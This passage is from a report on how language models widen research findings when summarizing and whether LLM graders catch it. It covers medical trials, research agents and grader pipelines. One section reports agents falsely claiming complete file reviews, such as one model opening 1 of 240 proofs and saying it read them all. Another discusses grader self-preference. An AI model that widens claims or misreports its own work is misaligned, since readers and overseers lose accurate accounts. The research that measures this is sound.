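# Whether automated graders can detect scope inflation that they also produce

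## Scope inflation and the graders meant to catch it

Scope inflation means restating a finding so that it covers more people, situations or times than its source supports. Language models often do this when they summarize research. People cannot read all of these summaries, so developers and researchers use other language models to check them. Those models may overlook the same inflation. The *writer* is the model that produces a summary, answer or report. The *grader*, called a "judge" in much of the literature, is the model or program that decides whether the text is faithful to its source.

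### A diabetes trial and its summary

*Once-Weekly Dulaglutide for the Treatment of Youths with Type 2 Diabetes* (2022) reports a randomized trial of an injected drug that lowers blood sugar. The investigators assigned 154 patients to placebo, 0.75 mg a week or 1.5 mg a week. After 26 weeks, glycated haemoglobin (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) had risen by 0.6 percentage points on placebo, and fallen by 0.6 points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher.

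In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected language model summaries of scientific abstracts. One summary, by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes, which is a much broader claim than the trial's own conclusion.

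| | Trial's conclusion | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg, once a week | none |
| Comparator | placebo | none |
| Duration | 26 weeks | none |
| Other treatment | with or without metformin or basal insulin | none |
| Body-mass index | no effect | none |
| Tense | past | present |
| Safety | no claim | "safe" |

Most of the difference is deletion. The model added only one new claim, a verdict on safety, which the investigators did not address in their conclusion. The claim has some support in the abstract's results section, which reports more gastrointestinal side effects on the drug than on placebo and a safety profile consistent with the one known from adults.

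The investigators had also broadened their claim slightly. Their conclusion refers to "youths", but every participant was aged 10 to 17 and had a body-mass index above the 85th percentile. Those limits appear only in the methods.

### Scope, strength and plainer errors

Omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the past tense is scope inflation, because it extends the finding to other doses, longer treatment and patients in general. Strength inflation keeps the same cases but states the finding with more certainty or force than the source supports, as when "may lower" becomes "lowers", or "lowers" becomes "substantially lowers". Changing "superior to placebo" to "effective", or an adult-like safety profile to "safe", is closer to strength inflation than to scope inflation.

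*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates scope and strength in much the same way, except that it counts deleting the conditions under which an effect appeared as a change of strength. By the definition above, this is a change of scope, since a claim with no stated dose also covers doses that nobody tested. The paper's separate results for scope and strength therefore don't match the categories used here exactly.

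Scope inflation often takes the form of a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A generic does not specify whether it applies to some, most or all of the category. Of the shifts that Peters and Chin-Yee tracked, the most frequent was from a quantified claim to a generic. They also counted shifts from past to present tense, and from describing a result to recommending an action.

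Scope inflation differs from the errors catalogued in earlier work on summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the unfaithful content in one-sentence news summaries into two kinds, both of which an annotator can underline. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the document, as when one system called Sadiq Khan, then a likely candidate for mayor of London, a former mayor. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that the document lacks, such as the first name Nigel, which another system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith.

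A widened claim may contain no incorrect words. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives an invented example from finance. The source reports that adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025, and the summary reports that digital advisory adoption rose 12%. The number and topic are right. The error lies entirely in the missing words, so a reader can find it only by checking the source for limits that the summary left out.

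Outright contradiction, by comparison, has become rare in at least some settings. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for scientific summarization, reports a rate of 0.4% or less for each of five models. Two annotators also rated 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions, and they disagreed only over whether statements were "supported" or "partially supported". *SciZoom* attributes those disagreements to imprecise numbers, so they are not evidence of scope inflation, but they do suggest that the difficult verdicts are now between full and partial support.

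That is also where widened claims fall. A 26-week trial of two doses does not entail that a drug is effective in general, so a grader that enforced strict entailment would reject the dulaglutide summary. But graders commonly check only whether the source supports the claim, and the trial is clearly evidence for it. Chen and colleagues point out that a mis-scoped claim is not an unsupported one, so a metric built to measure support does not detect the error. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot benchmark for scientific briefings, finds the same gap in claim verification and citation checking. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark on turning papers into policy briefs, leading models acting as verifiers often labelled overstated claims as fully supported.

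Scope inflation is also harder to detect in reports that draw on many documents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for conclusions that some of the cited evidence partly supports but that are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. In one example, a report favours one technique for generating images over systems built around Stable Diffusion. One cited paper supports this with human ratings in which its model, Emu3, beat a Stable Diffusion model, but a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower than that rival on an automatic benchmark. A grader that stops at the first supporting passage will pass the claim. All seven systems in the study, several of them current in late 2026, produced smoothed claims.

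### Why the source sets the standard

Faithfulness is agreement between a text and its source, whether or not the source is true. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summarization errors, a summary that describes water as odourless is correct but unfaithful, because the source passage states that water has a smell.

Peters and Chin-Yee applied this standard to scope by counting any broadening beyond the original text as an overgeneralization. They did not assess whether the scientists' own generalizations were warranted. They reasoned that someone who asks only for a summary wants the claims in the text, and that researchers may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

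The dulaglutide summary shows that a broad claim can be unfaithful to its source and still largely true. In November 2022, three months after the trial was published, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action* (Archdeacon, 2022), recommended extending the drug's approval to patients aged 10 and over based on the same trial. The current US label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* as revised in March 2026, describes safety and effectiveness in that age group as established. A grader that consulted the label instead of the abstract could reasonably pass the model's sentence.

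But the regulator had far more than an abstract to support the word "safe". Archdeacon drew on reviews of the full trial data, including safety results from a second 26-week period, and on pharmacology and animal studies of sexual maturation. The FDA also kept limits that the model dropped. The maximum weekly dose on the label is 4.5 mg for adults but 1.5 mg for children, and at the time of the memo the manufacturer had yet to submit a separate required trial of the higher doses in patients aged 10 to 17. The model's sentence gives no dose, so it covers those higher doses too. According to the label, nobody has established the drug's safety or effectiveness in children under 10.

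Checking a summary against its source doesn't reveal whether the source itself claims too much. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalize from their samples automatically, and often without sufficient evidence. A summary that repeats an overbroad abstract will pass a faithfulness check, and should, because the check protects readers only from what the summary's writer adds.

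Maynez and colleagues also make a reasonable case for a looser rule, under which a summary may add background knowledge if the result is better and still factual. One of their systems correctly added the year of the London election, 2016, which the article did not mention. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their data were wrong, so the rule would have allowed few of them. It also seems poorly suited to scope, because removing a dose changes what the reader thinks the trial tested, while adding a year leaves the article's evidence as it was.

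### From source to benchmark score

In automated grading, the writer summarizes a source. The grader then reads the source and the summary and gives a verdict, which may be a yes or no, or a mark on a scale. The writer's benchmark score is the average verdict over many sources, and developers use that score to compare models.

People can do the grader's job, and researchers still use human verdicts as the standard for checking automated graders. An *expert label* is such a verdict from a qualified reader. Collecting these labels takes a lot of work and money. Maynez and colleagues trained annotators and collected three judgements on each of 2,500 article-summary pairs. Although each summary was a single sentence, the team used only 500 of the 11,334 test articles because labelling the whole set would have cost too much. Peters and Chin-Yee had people code 4,900 summaries and fixed that total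 in advance to keep the labelling manageable. Singha Roy and colleagues used language models to score roughly 5,700 claims. One of the systems they tested drew on some of the smallest evidence pools in the study, but even those contained about ten documents and 40,000 to 55,000 words, which few experts would read to check a handful of conclusions.

Two numbers describe how well a grader stands in for the expert:

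- Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader flags. The remainder is its miss rate.
- Specificity is the share of error-free items that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose experts find scope inflation in 30 of 100 summaries, and a grader flags 12 of those 30 along with 7 of the 70 clean ones. Its sensitivity is 40%, its miss rate 60% and its specificity 90%. A grader that flags nothing would have a specificity of 100% and agree with the experts on 70 of the 100 summaries, but it would miss all 30 inflated ones. Overall agreement therefore cannot replace sensitivity, especially when errors are uncommon.

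### Three explanations for a missed error

If a grader passes the dulaglutide summary, we cannot tell why from the verdict alone. One possibility is that the grader misses this type of error no matter who wrote the text. It may be good at detecting wrong names and numbers but poor at detecting a missing duration.

A shared blind spot is a narrower failing, in which a grader is more likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. In the study, 432 people and two chatbots rated research conclusions on five-point scales. Laypeople rated generic conclusions as more credible and more widely applicable than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were about a full point above the laypeople's.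 Asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% among the human participants. So at least one model tends both to prefer generics and to find them convincing. The preference is not universal, since DeepSeek, like most of the people, preferred "this study suggests". Neither model was grading a summary against a source, so the experiment makes a shared blind spot plausible but does not show that one exists.

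A grader with a self-preference bias scores its own text higher than equally good text by others. This bias should appear even when the text contains no scope inflation for the grader to miss.

Separating these explanations takes a crossed experiment. Several models summarize the same sources, experts label every summary, and every model grades all of them. Take one model, A, in its role as grader:

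- General insensitivity predicts that A misses dropped doses at about the same high rate in everyone's summaries, whether or not A dropped the dose in its own summary of that source.
- A shared blind spot predicts a difference within the summaries that *other* writers produced. A should miss more dropped doses on the sources where it dropped the dose itself. Favouritism towards its own text cannot explain that pattern, because A wrote none of the text in question.
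- Self-preference predicts that A marks its own summaries above those that experts consider equally faithful, including summaries with no errors in them.

Comparing A's marks for its own summaries with its marks for everyone else's cannot separate two of the explanations, because A's habitual errors are concentrated in its own summaries.

A's misses as a grader may line up with its errors as a writer only because some limits are easy for any model to miss. For example, if an age range appears only in a methods section, every writer may drop it and every grader may overlook it. The remedy is to check whether A's misses match its own errors more closely than they match model B's errors on the same sources. This fails if all the models drop the same limits every time, because there is then no variation to compare, and a blind spot they all share can't be told apart from general insensitivity.

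Chen and colleagues instead tried to avoid the problem by using a different model family for each step. One produced the edited claims, a second checked them and a third did the grading, while human annotators decided whether each edit really made the claim exceed its evidence. No grader evaluates text from its own family, so the design rules out self-preference in the ordinary sense. It does less to rule out a shared blind spot, because separate families can learn the same habits from similar training text.

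## How often language models widen claims when they write

The dulaglutide summary is one of 4,900 that Peters and Chin-Yee collected from ten models. They chose four in January 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2) and tested six newer ones in March 2025 (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet). The results therefore describe models well behind those in use in late 2026. Newer evidence comes from two studies of AI agents, one on research reports and one on file reviews.

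### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Of the 4,900 summaries, 4,300 condense abstracts and 600 condense full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four medical journals (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and half from four journals with a broader scope, including *Nature* and *Science*. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest written by specialists for specialists, had published its own summary of each full article.

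Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication labelled the conclusions of every text as "generalized" or "restricted". A text counted as generalized if any of its result claims was a generic, was in the present tense, or recommended an action, as in "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients". A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, independently labelled 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree completely. This is high, so other people applying the same rules would probably get similar counts.

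Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how far each model's summaries exceeded that number under three prompts: a plain request, a request to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
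| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | | |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |

In the paper's headline result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 widened the conclusions of 26 to 73% of these abstracts. This range understates the worst case because it counts all the abstracts, and only 80 had a restricted conclusion that could be widened. LLaMA 3.3 widened 73 of those 80, or 91%, under the accuracy prompt.

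In the science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had generalized conclusions, so the models had much less room to widen claims. When given the plain prompt, the four older models produced between 83 and 91 generalized conclusions. The evidence of widening therefore comes almost entirely from medicine, where authors tend to report results in the past tense.

Peters and Chin-Yee count six of the ten models as producing text significantly broader than the abstracts. Five is the safer number, because the p-value for ChatGPT-4.5 (0.047) is above the paper's own corrected threshold of 0.025. No Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts. Setting a model's temperature, which controls how varied its text is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

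The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in the *Journal Watch* summaries. The *Journal Watch* summaries, written by specialists, did not differ significantly from the articles. Odds grow much faster than percentages when an event is common, so an odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean that the models widened claims five times as often. For instance, LLaMA 3.3's odds ratio against the medical abstracts was 39, but the share of generalized conclusions rose from 20% in the abstracts to at most 93% in its summaries. The 4.85 is pooled across models, whose odds ratios ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude, and *Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, may be more careful than most human science writing.

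The accuracy prompt backfired, raising the odds of a generalized conclusion across models by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Five of the six models that received all three prompts widened claims most under this one, while the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, widened them least under it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test it. A simpler possibility is that models take "inaccuracies" to mean false facts or excess certainty, which would not include leaving out a dose or a time limit. The study tested only one wording, so the result may not hold for other accuracy prompts.

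### Can a present-tense generic be justified?

"The drug lowers blood sugar" may be a good conclusion from a trial in which the drug lowered blood sugar. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such generalizations are often warranted, and that readers want to know what a result means for them now.

The objection affects almost everything in the table, because in practice the label depends on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so any text with a generic also has a present-tense claim. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the four older models, the number of newly generalized conclusions equals the number of shifts from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and prompt.

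Some of these shifts are slight. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with fewer, and kept both the population and the comparison. Another abstract reported that patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin is more effective after these operations, and left out both the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period. The coding counts each summary as one widened conclusion. It can also miss widening, since a summary that left out the dose and duration but stayed in the past tense would count as restricted.

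Readers also differ in how they respond to tense. In the ratings experiment by Peters and colleagues, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied. But psychologists marked them down by about half a point more than laypeople, who still treated them as broad. The two chatbots lowered their ratings even less than laypeople, if at all. Changing the tense of a summary may therefore affect what specialists take from it but make little difference to general readers.

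Still, the models' shifts were more than neutral rewording. The specialists at *Journal Watch* condensed the same articles without a significant change in scope, so brevity did not require one. Most of the models' shifts also widened the claims. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o widened 48 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts and narrowed only 3 of the 20 generalized ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet widened 14 of the 80 and narrowed 3 of the 20, similar rates that suggest little bias either way.

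The counts are good evidence that most of these models tended to use broader wording than their sources, but much weaker evidence of how many of the broader claims were wrong, which the study did not assess. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release on the study, overlooks this when it reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

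### Reports that draw on many documents

More recent models appear in the study of "smoothing" by Singha Roy and colleagues, from October 2026. They gave 125 research questions from four benchmarks to seven systems that search for documents and write cited reports. Their scoring pipeline, SmoothScore, then checks each report in five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges and conditions intact.
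2. For every conclusion and every cited document, a "support" agent collects the evidence in its favour and a "skeptic" agent collects whatever limits or contradicts it.
3. Another step lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents address, such as performance or cost, and merges duplicates.
4. The pipeline files each piece of evidence under its aspect, so that findings on the same point sit together.
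5. A grader reads the conclusion and the sorted evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

The score reflects the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful. A score of 1 means no change is needed, and a 2 means the conclusion needs an added caveat. A 3 means its scope, certainty or another material part must change. A 4 means the conclusion must be much narrower or openly mixed, and a 5 means it must be replaced with a different one. Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim materially smoothed if it scores 3 or above and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or above.

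SmoothScore penalizes scope inflation, conclusive language ("definitively proves"), and claims that several techniques work together when the sources tested each one alone. Some of the clearest cases involve scope inflation. One report stated that models built on self-attention need far fewer parameters and overfit less, but the cited evidence supported such advantages only for some image models in particular comparisons, and the claim scored 4.

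The table gives results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets, and the share of cited pages that each system opened while writing.

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
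| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | unknown |

The other three benchmarks show the same broad pattern, with the two GPT systems lowest and Gemini highest. Every system had material smoothing in more than a fifth of its conclusions on every benchmark.

To find out what reduces smoothing, the team had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions. In some versions, they turned web search off and supplied the full text of the documents cited in the original report. In some, they added calibration instructions, which told the model to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only when the sources warranted it.

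| Materially smoothed claims | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Combining documents and instructions cut the rate by more than half in both models. The new versions often kept the takeaway and restored its limits. One original report concluded that a system learning new tasks should protect its old knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way and never freeze it permanently, even though the cited evidence showed freezing could work. The version written with documents and instructions listed freezing as one of several options, and the score fell from 4 to 1.

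These instructions did better than the 2025 accuracy prompt, perhaps because they specify which limits to keep, but the models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. The instructions also closely resemble the scoring rubric, so some of the gain may come from wording that suits this grader.

### A grader from the same family

That grader was OpenAI's GPT-5, and GPT-5-mini handled the four earlier steps. The two systems with the best scores, Luna and Sol, are also OpenAI models, so self-preference could also explain their lead.

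Singha Roy and colleagues ran a partial check in which two of them scored 73 claims by hand with the same rubric, without knowing which system had written them. Their scores were identical on 58% of the claims and within one point on 96%. GPT-5 matched the first annotator about as well, with 56% identical and 93% within one point. But that annotator agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's judgments that a claim was materially smoothed. The percentages in the tables above may therefore be too high by a human reader's standard, although the two annotators also disagreed fairly often about which claims were materially smoothed.

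The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the 73 claims. These are the mean scores, where lower means less smoothing:

| Scored by | Luna's claims | DR Tulu's claims | Gemini Deep Research's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four put Luna first and Gemini last, so favouritism by GPT-5 cannot fully explain the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the worst score to a Gemini system. But the size of Luna's lead is in doubt. GPT-5 scored Luna more leniently than the annotator did and the other two systems more harshly, as self-preference would produce. It put Luna 0.89 points ahead of DR Tulu, while the annotator's scores put the gap at 0.20. The graders from other companies also gave larger gaps than the annotator (0.63 and 0.44),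 so part of the difference may come from something automated graders have in common.

None of the 73 claims came from a Claude system, so only GPT-5's grades support the finding that Luna and Sol smooth about half as often as Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5. Even with a different final grader, GPT-5-mini still finds the evidence. If it misses a limitation that a GPT writer also missed, that limitation won't reach any later grader. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna an average score of 2.88, almost the level of material smoothing.

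The before-and-after results for Sonnet 5 are more reliable than the ranking. Sonnet 5 wrote all four versions of its reports and the same grader scored them, so bias towards a model family cannot explain the fall from 61% to 25%.

### Agents that overstate what they have read

Agents can also overstate how much of the material they looked at. This resembles scope inflation, because a statement about part of the evidence becomes one about all of it. It is not strictly scope inflation, since the claim is about the agent's own work and not a source's finding.

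In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of 100 to 519 files. The five tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a planning brief for a software team. Every set fit within each proprietary model's context window. The prompts included a request that the agents report how they had scoped the review, and put no pressure on them to mislead. Logs of each agent's actions showed which files it had opened, and a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened.

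In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete runs:

- 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% did not mention the gap.
- 19.6% disclosed it.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs with a false claim of complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

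In a separate experiment with six of the models, the team either required or forbade the use of subagents, additional agents that take on part of the work. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

The grader here was Claude Opus 4.8, and the ranking again partly favours models from the grader's own company. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs, at 59%, and the three GPT-5.6 models had the highest, from 90 to 96%. However, Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than several models from other companies. Luna, which did very well under a GPT grader, came last here, but the tasks were different. This grader also had less room for favouritism because it received a list of the files that each agent had and had not touched. When run eight times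 on each incomplete review, it gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases, but a biased grader can also be consistent.

### Why models widen claims

One proposed cause is human feedback. Developers commonly fine-tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to narrow and hedged ones. Their own data offer little support for this. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, widened claims less than most of the other new models, but this is one model, and it differs from the others in many other ways. They also cite earlier research in which training on human feedback left models overconfident or less likely to hedge, which makes the idea plausible for strength inflation.

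The survey by Peters and colleagues is partial evidence against the idea that raters reward generics, if raters think like its participants. Most participants preferred "this study suggests" to a bare generic, and participants overall rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than generics. However, rating a chatbot's answer for helpfulness is a different task, and the same participants found hedged conclusions less credible than unhedged ones. ChatGPT-5's stated reason for choosing the generic was that hedging "can dilute the message" for non-experts, which is at least consistent with training to please a general audience.

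The case that training causes overclaiming is stronger for agents that exaggerate their own work. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI later rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming.

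Models may also widen claims because they learn from scientific papers and pick up scientists' habit of generalizing beyond their samples. Such wording is common, as the 88 generalized conclusions among 100 science abstracts show. But this habit alone does not explain why models widened the claims of abstracts that were restricted to begin with, an objection Peters raises in the Utrecht University release. It also does not explain why models differ, since Claude and LLaMA presumably learned from much the same literature.

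The remaining explanation is that systems do not read what they cite. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which rarely have room for a paper's limitations. This explanation has experimental support, since supplying the full documents reduced smoothing in both models that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, but the effect was modest without the calibration instructions. Opening more pages was also not reliably associated with less smoothing. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions, although it never receives the raw pages. A separate model reads them and passes on extracts chosen to match what QUEST was searching for. The figures for the Claude systems are hard to compare with the rest because Anthropic's search tool encrypts its results and may already supply much of a page's text.

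The models that wrote the 2025 summaries had the entire abstract and still dropped its limits, so unread sources cannot explain why they widened the claims. In long reports, access to the source clearly reduces widening, but the largest reductions came when the model also had explicit instructions to keep the source's limits.

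## How an automated grader checks a claim, and where scope gets lost

Checking a summary against its source can involve four steps. The grader splits the summary into claims, finds the evidence for each claim, compares the two, and combines the verdicts into a score. Scope can drop out at every step. Take this invented trial report as the source:

> The trial enrolled 80 adults over 65 with insomnia, none of whom took sleeping pills. After eight weeks of an online course, 52 of the 80 slept better.

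A language model summarizes the study's result as "People with insomnia sleep better after the online course." This omits the age limit, the absence of pills, the eight weeks, and the 28 participants who did not sleep better.

Four kinds of grader are common, and many systems combine them:

- Decomposition graders go through all four steps, checking one short claim at a time.
- Entailment models, which are often small, decide whether one text follows from another.
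- Rubric-based graders are general-purpose language models that apply written criteria and return a label or a mark.
- Pairwise graders read two texts and pick the better one.

### Splitting the summary into claims

Many decomposition graders follow the method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). They had language models write biographies, and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Because a single verdict on such a sentence would hide the mixture, they broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A text's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported. A model's FActScore is the average over its texts, excluding refusals, and ChatGPT's was 58%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same steps and formula.

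Splitting works well when a sentence joins two facts with "and". In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for breaking text into claims, one sentence reports that Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Each half means the same on its own. Splitting off a condition changes the meaning of the rest of the sentence, because the condition limits who or what the rest is about.

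Suppose a second model writes a narrower summary of the invented trial: "People with insomnia sleep better after the online course if they are over 65 and take no sleeping pills." A splitter could produce these pieces:

| From the narrower summary | From the widened summary |
|---|---|
| People with insomnia sleep better after the online course. | People with insomnia sleep better after the online course. |
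| These people are over 65. | |
| They take no sleeping pills. | |

The central claim is now identical in both columns. A lenient grader accepts it and gives both summaries 100%. A strict grader rejects it and gives the narrower summary 67% and the widened one 0%. This ranks the summaries correctly but penalizes the second model for a claim it never made. Some splitting rules make this outcome more likely. The check for atomic claims in *CREDENCE* treats an adverbial clause as a sign that a claim needs further splitting, and "if they are over 65" is an adverbial clause.

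Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, call such pieces "too atomic". Their example is a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the European Athletics Championships. Without the word "footballer", a grader may match the claim to evidence about someone else with the same name. The remedy is decontextualization, or rewriting a claim so that it stands alone. Gunjal and Durrett say the rewritten claim must keep the meaning it had in context and should add as little as possible.

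The second criterion matters because added context can make a correct claim unsupported. If "the album was released in 2018" becomes "the compilation album was released in 2018", a source that confirms the date but never mentions a compilation no longer supports the claim. In the paper's tests of two rewriting methods, this kind of problem affected about 6% of claims on average.

Gunjal and Durrett list qualifications among the details that a rewrite may need to restore, so their first criterion would cover "over 65". Their method would not restore it, because the method assumes the ambiguity lies in a single entity, such as a person's name. Newer systems address the relation between the pieces more directly. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a checklist on whether the pieces stand alone and preserve the relationships in the original sentence.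 The prompt that Singha Roy and colleagues used to extract conclusions calls keeping only the assertive half of a hedged statement "the worst possible error".

A simpler option is to check whole sentences instead of splitting them into atomic facts. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model and the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, compared the two methods. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) only from 75.3% to 75.6% and roughly doubled the cost.

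Careful splitting preserves only the limits that the writer kept in the summary. Decontextualization takes context from the summary, so it cannot restore an age limit that appears only in the source.

### Finding the evidence

When the source is long or there are many sources, the grader usually works from retrieved passages. A search for the invented claim would rank the sentence that mentions the course and better sleep higher than the one about age and sleeping pills, which shares little with the claim except the word "insomnia". If the search returns only the first sentence, the grader cannot detect that the claim leaves out the limits in the second.

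Retrieval of this kind can look very effective for errors in general. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of a grader's ability to find errors. This is stronger evidence for wrong names and numbers, which tend to have a matching passage in the source, than for omitted limits, where the sentence stating the limit may not resemble the claim.

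The rule for combining documents can also discard a limit on scope. In *MiniCheck*, the grader checks a claim against each document separately and accepts it if any document supports it. Suppose a second trial found no benefit from the online course in adults under 40. The claim about "people with insomnia" would still pass because of the first trial, no matter how many documents like the second one the grader read. The rule suits questions that one good source can settle, such as whether an event took place.

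Singha Roy and colleagues prompt their "skeptic" agent, which looks for limiting evidence, to separate evidence against a claim from evidence that confirms a limit the claim already states. For example, a finding of no benefit for people on sleeping pills would count against the widened summary but not the narrower one.

### Comparing the claim with the evidence

A text entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation where the text is true. One possible situation where the text is true and the claim is false is enough to show that entailment fails. Suppose 52 of the 80 participants slept better, but the course would do nothing for anyone else with insomnia. The trial report would be accurate and the summary false, so the report does not entail the summary.

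The exact wording decides which inferences hold:

- "Some participants slept better" entails "some people with insomnia slept better", because the participants are people with insomnia.
- "Most participants slept better" does not entail "most people with insomnia slept better", because the participants may be a tiny and unusual part of the larger group. The same is true of "all".
- "Most participants slept better" does not entail "people with insomnia sleep better". The generic covers people outside the trial, and the report contains no results for them.

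Deleting a limit does not always widen a claim. "Most participants slept better" leaves out the age range but still follows from the report, because "participants" limits the claim to people in the trial. To detect scope inflation, a grader therefore has to work out which cases the remaining words cover, rather than just check which of the source's qualifiers are missing.

Many readers would still accept "people with insomnia sleep better" as a fair paraphrase, perhaps because they know the text summarizes one study and silently add "in this study". Standards for human labels differ on whether such a paraphrase is supported. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, define support as strict logical implication. They note that an older, widely used framework relies instead on the judgement of an idealized "generic hearer" and does not allow for differences in annotators'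 backgrounds.

Language models can be even looser and accept evidence that is only on the same topic as the claim. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested this with small open models on fact-checking. Llama 3.1 8B reached 67% accuracy on one dataset, but the evidence it cited entailed the claim in only 30% of its "supports" verdicts, according to an entailment model.

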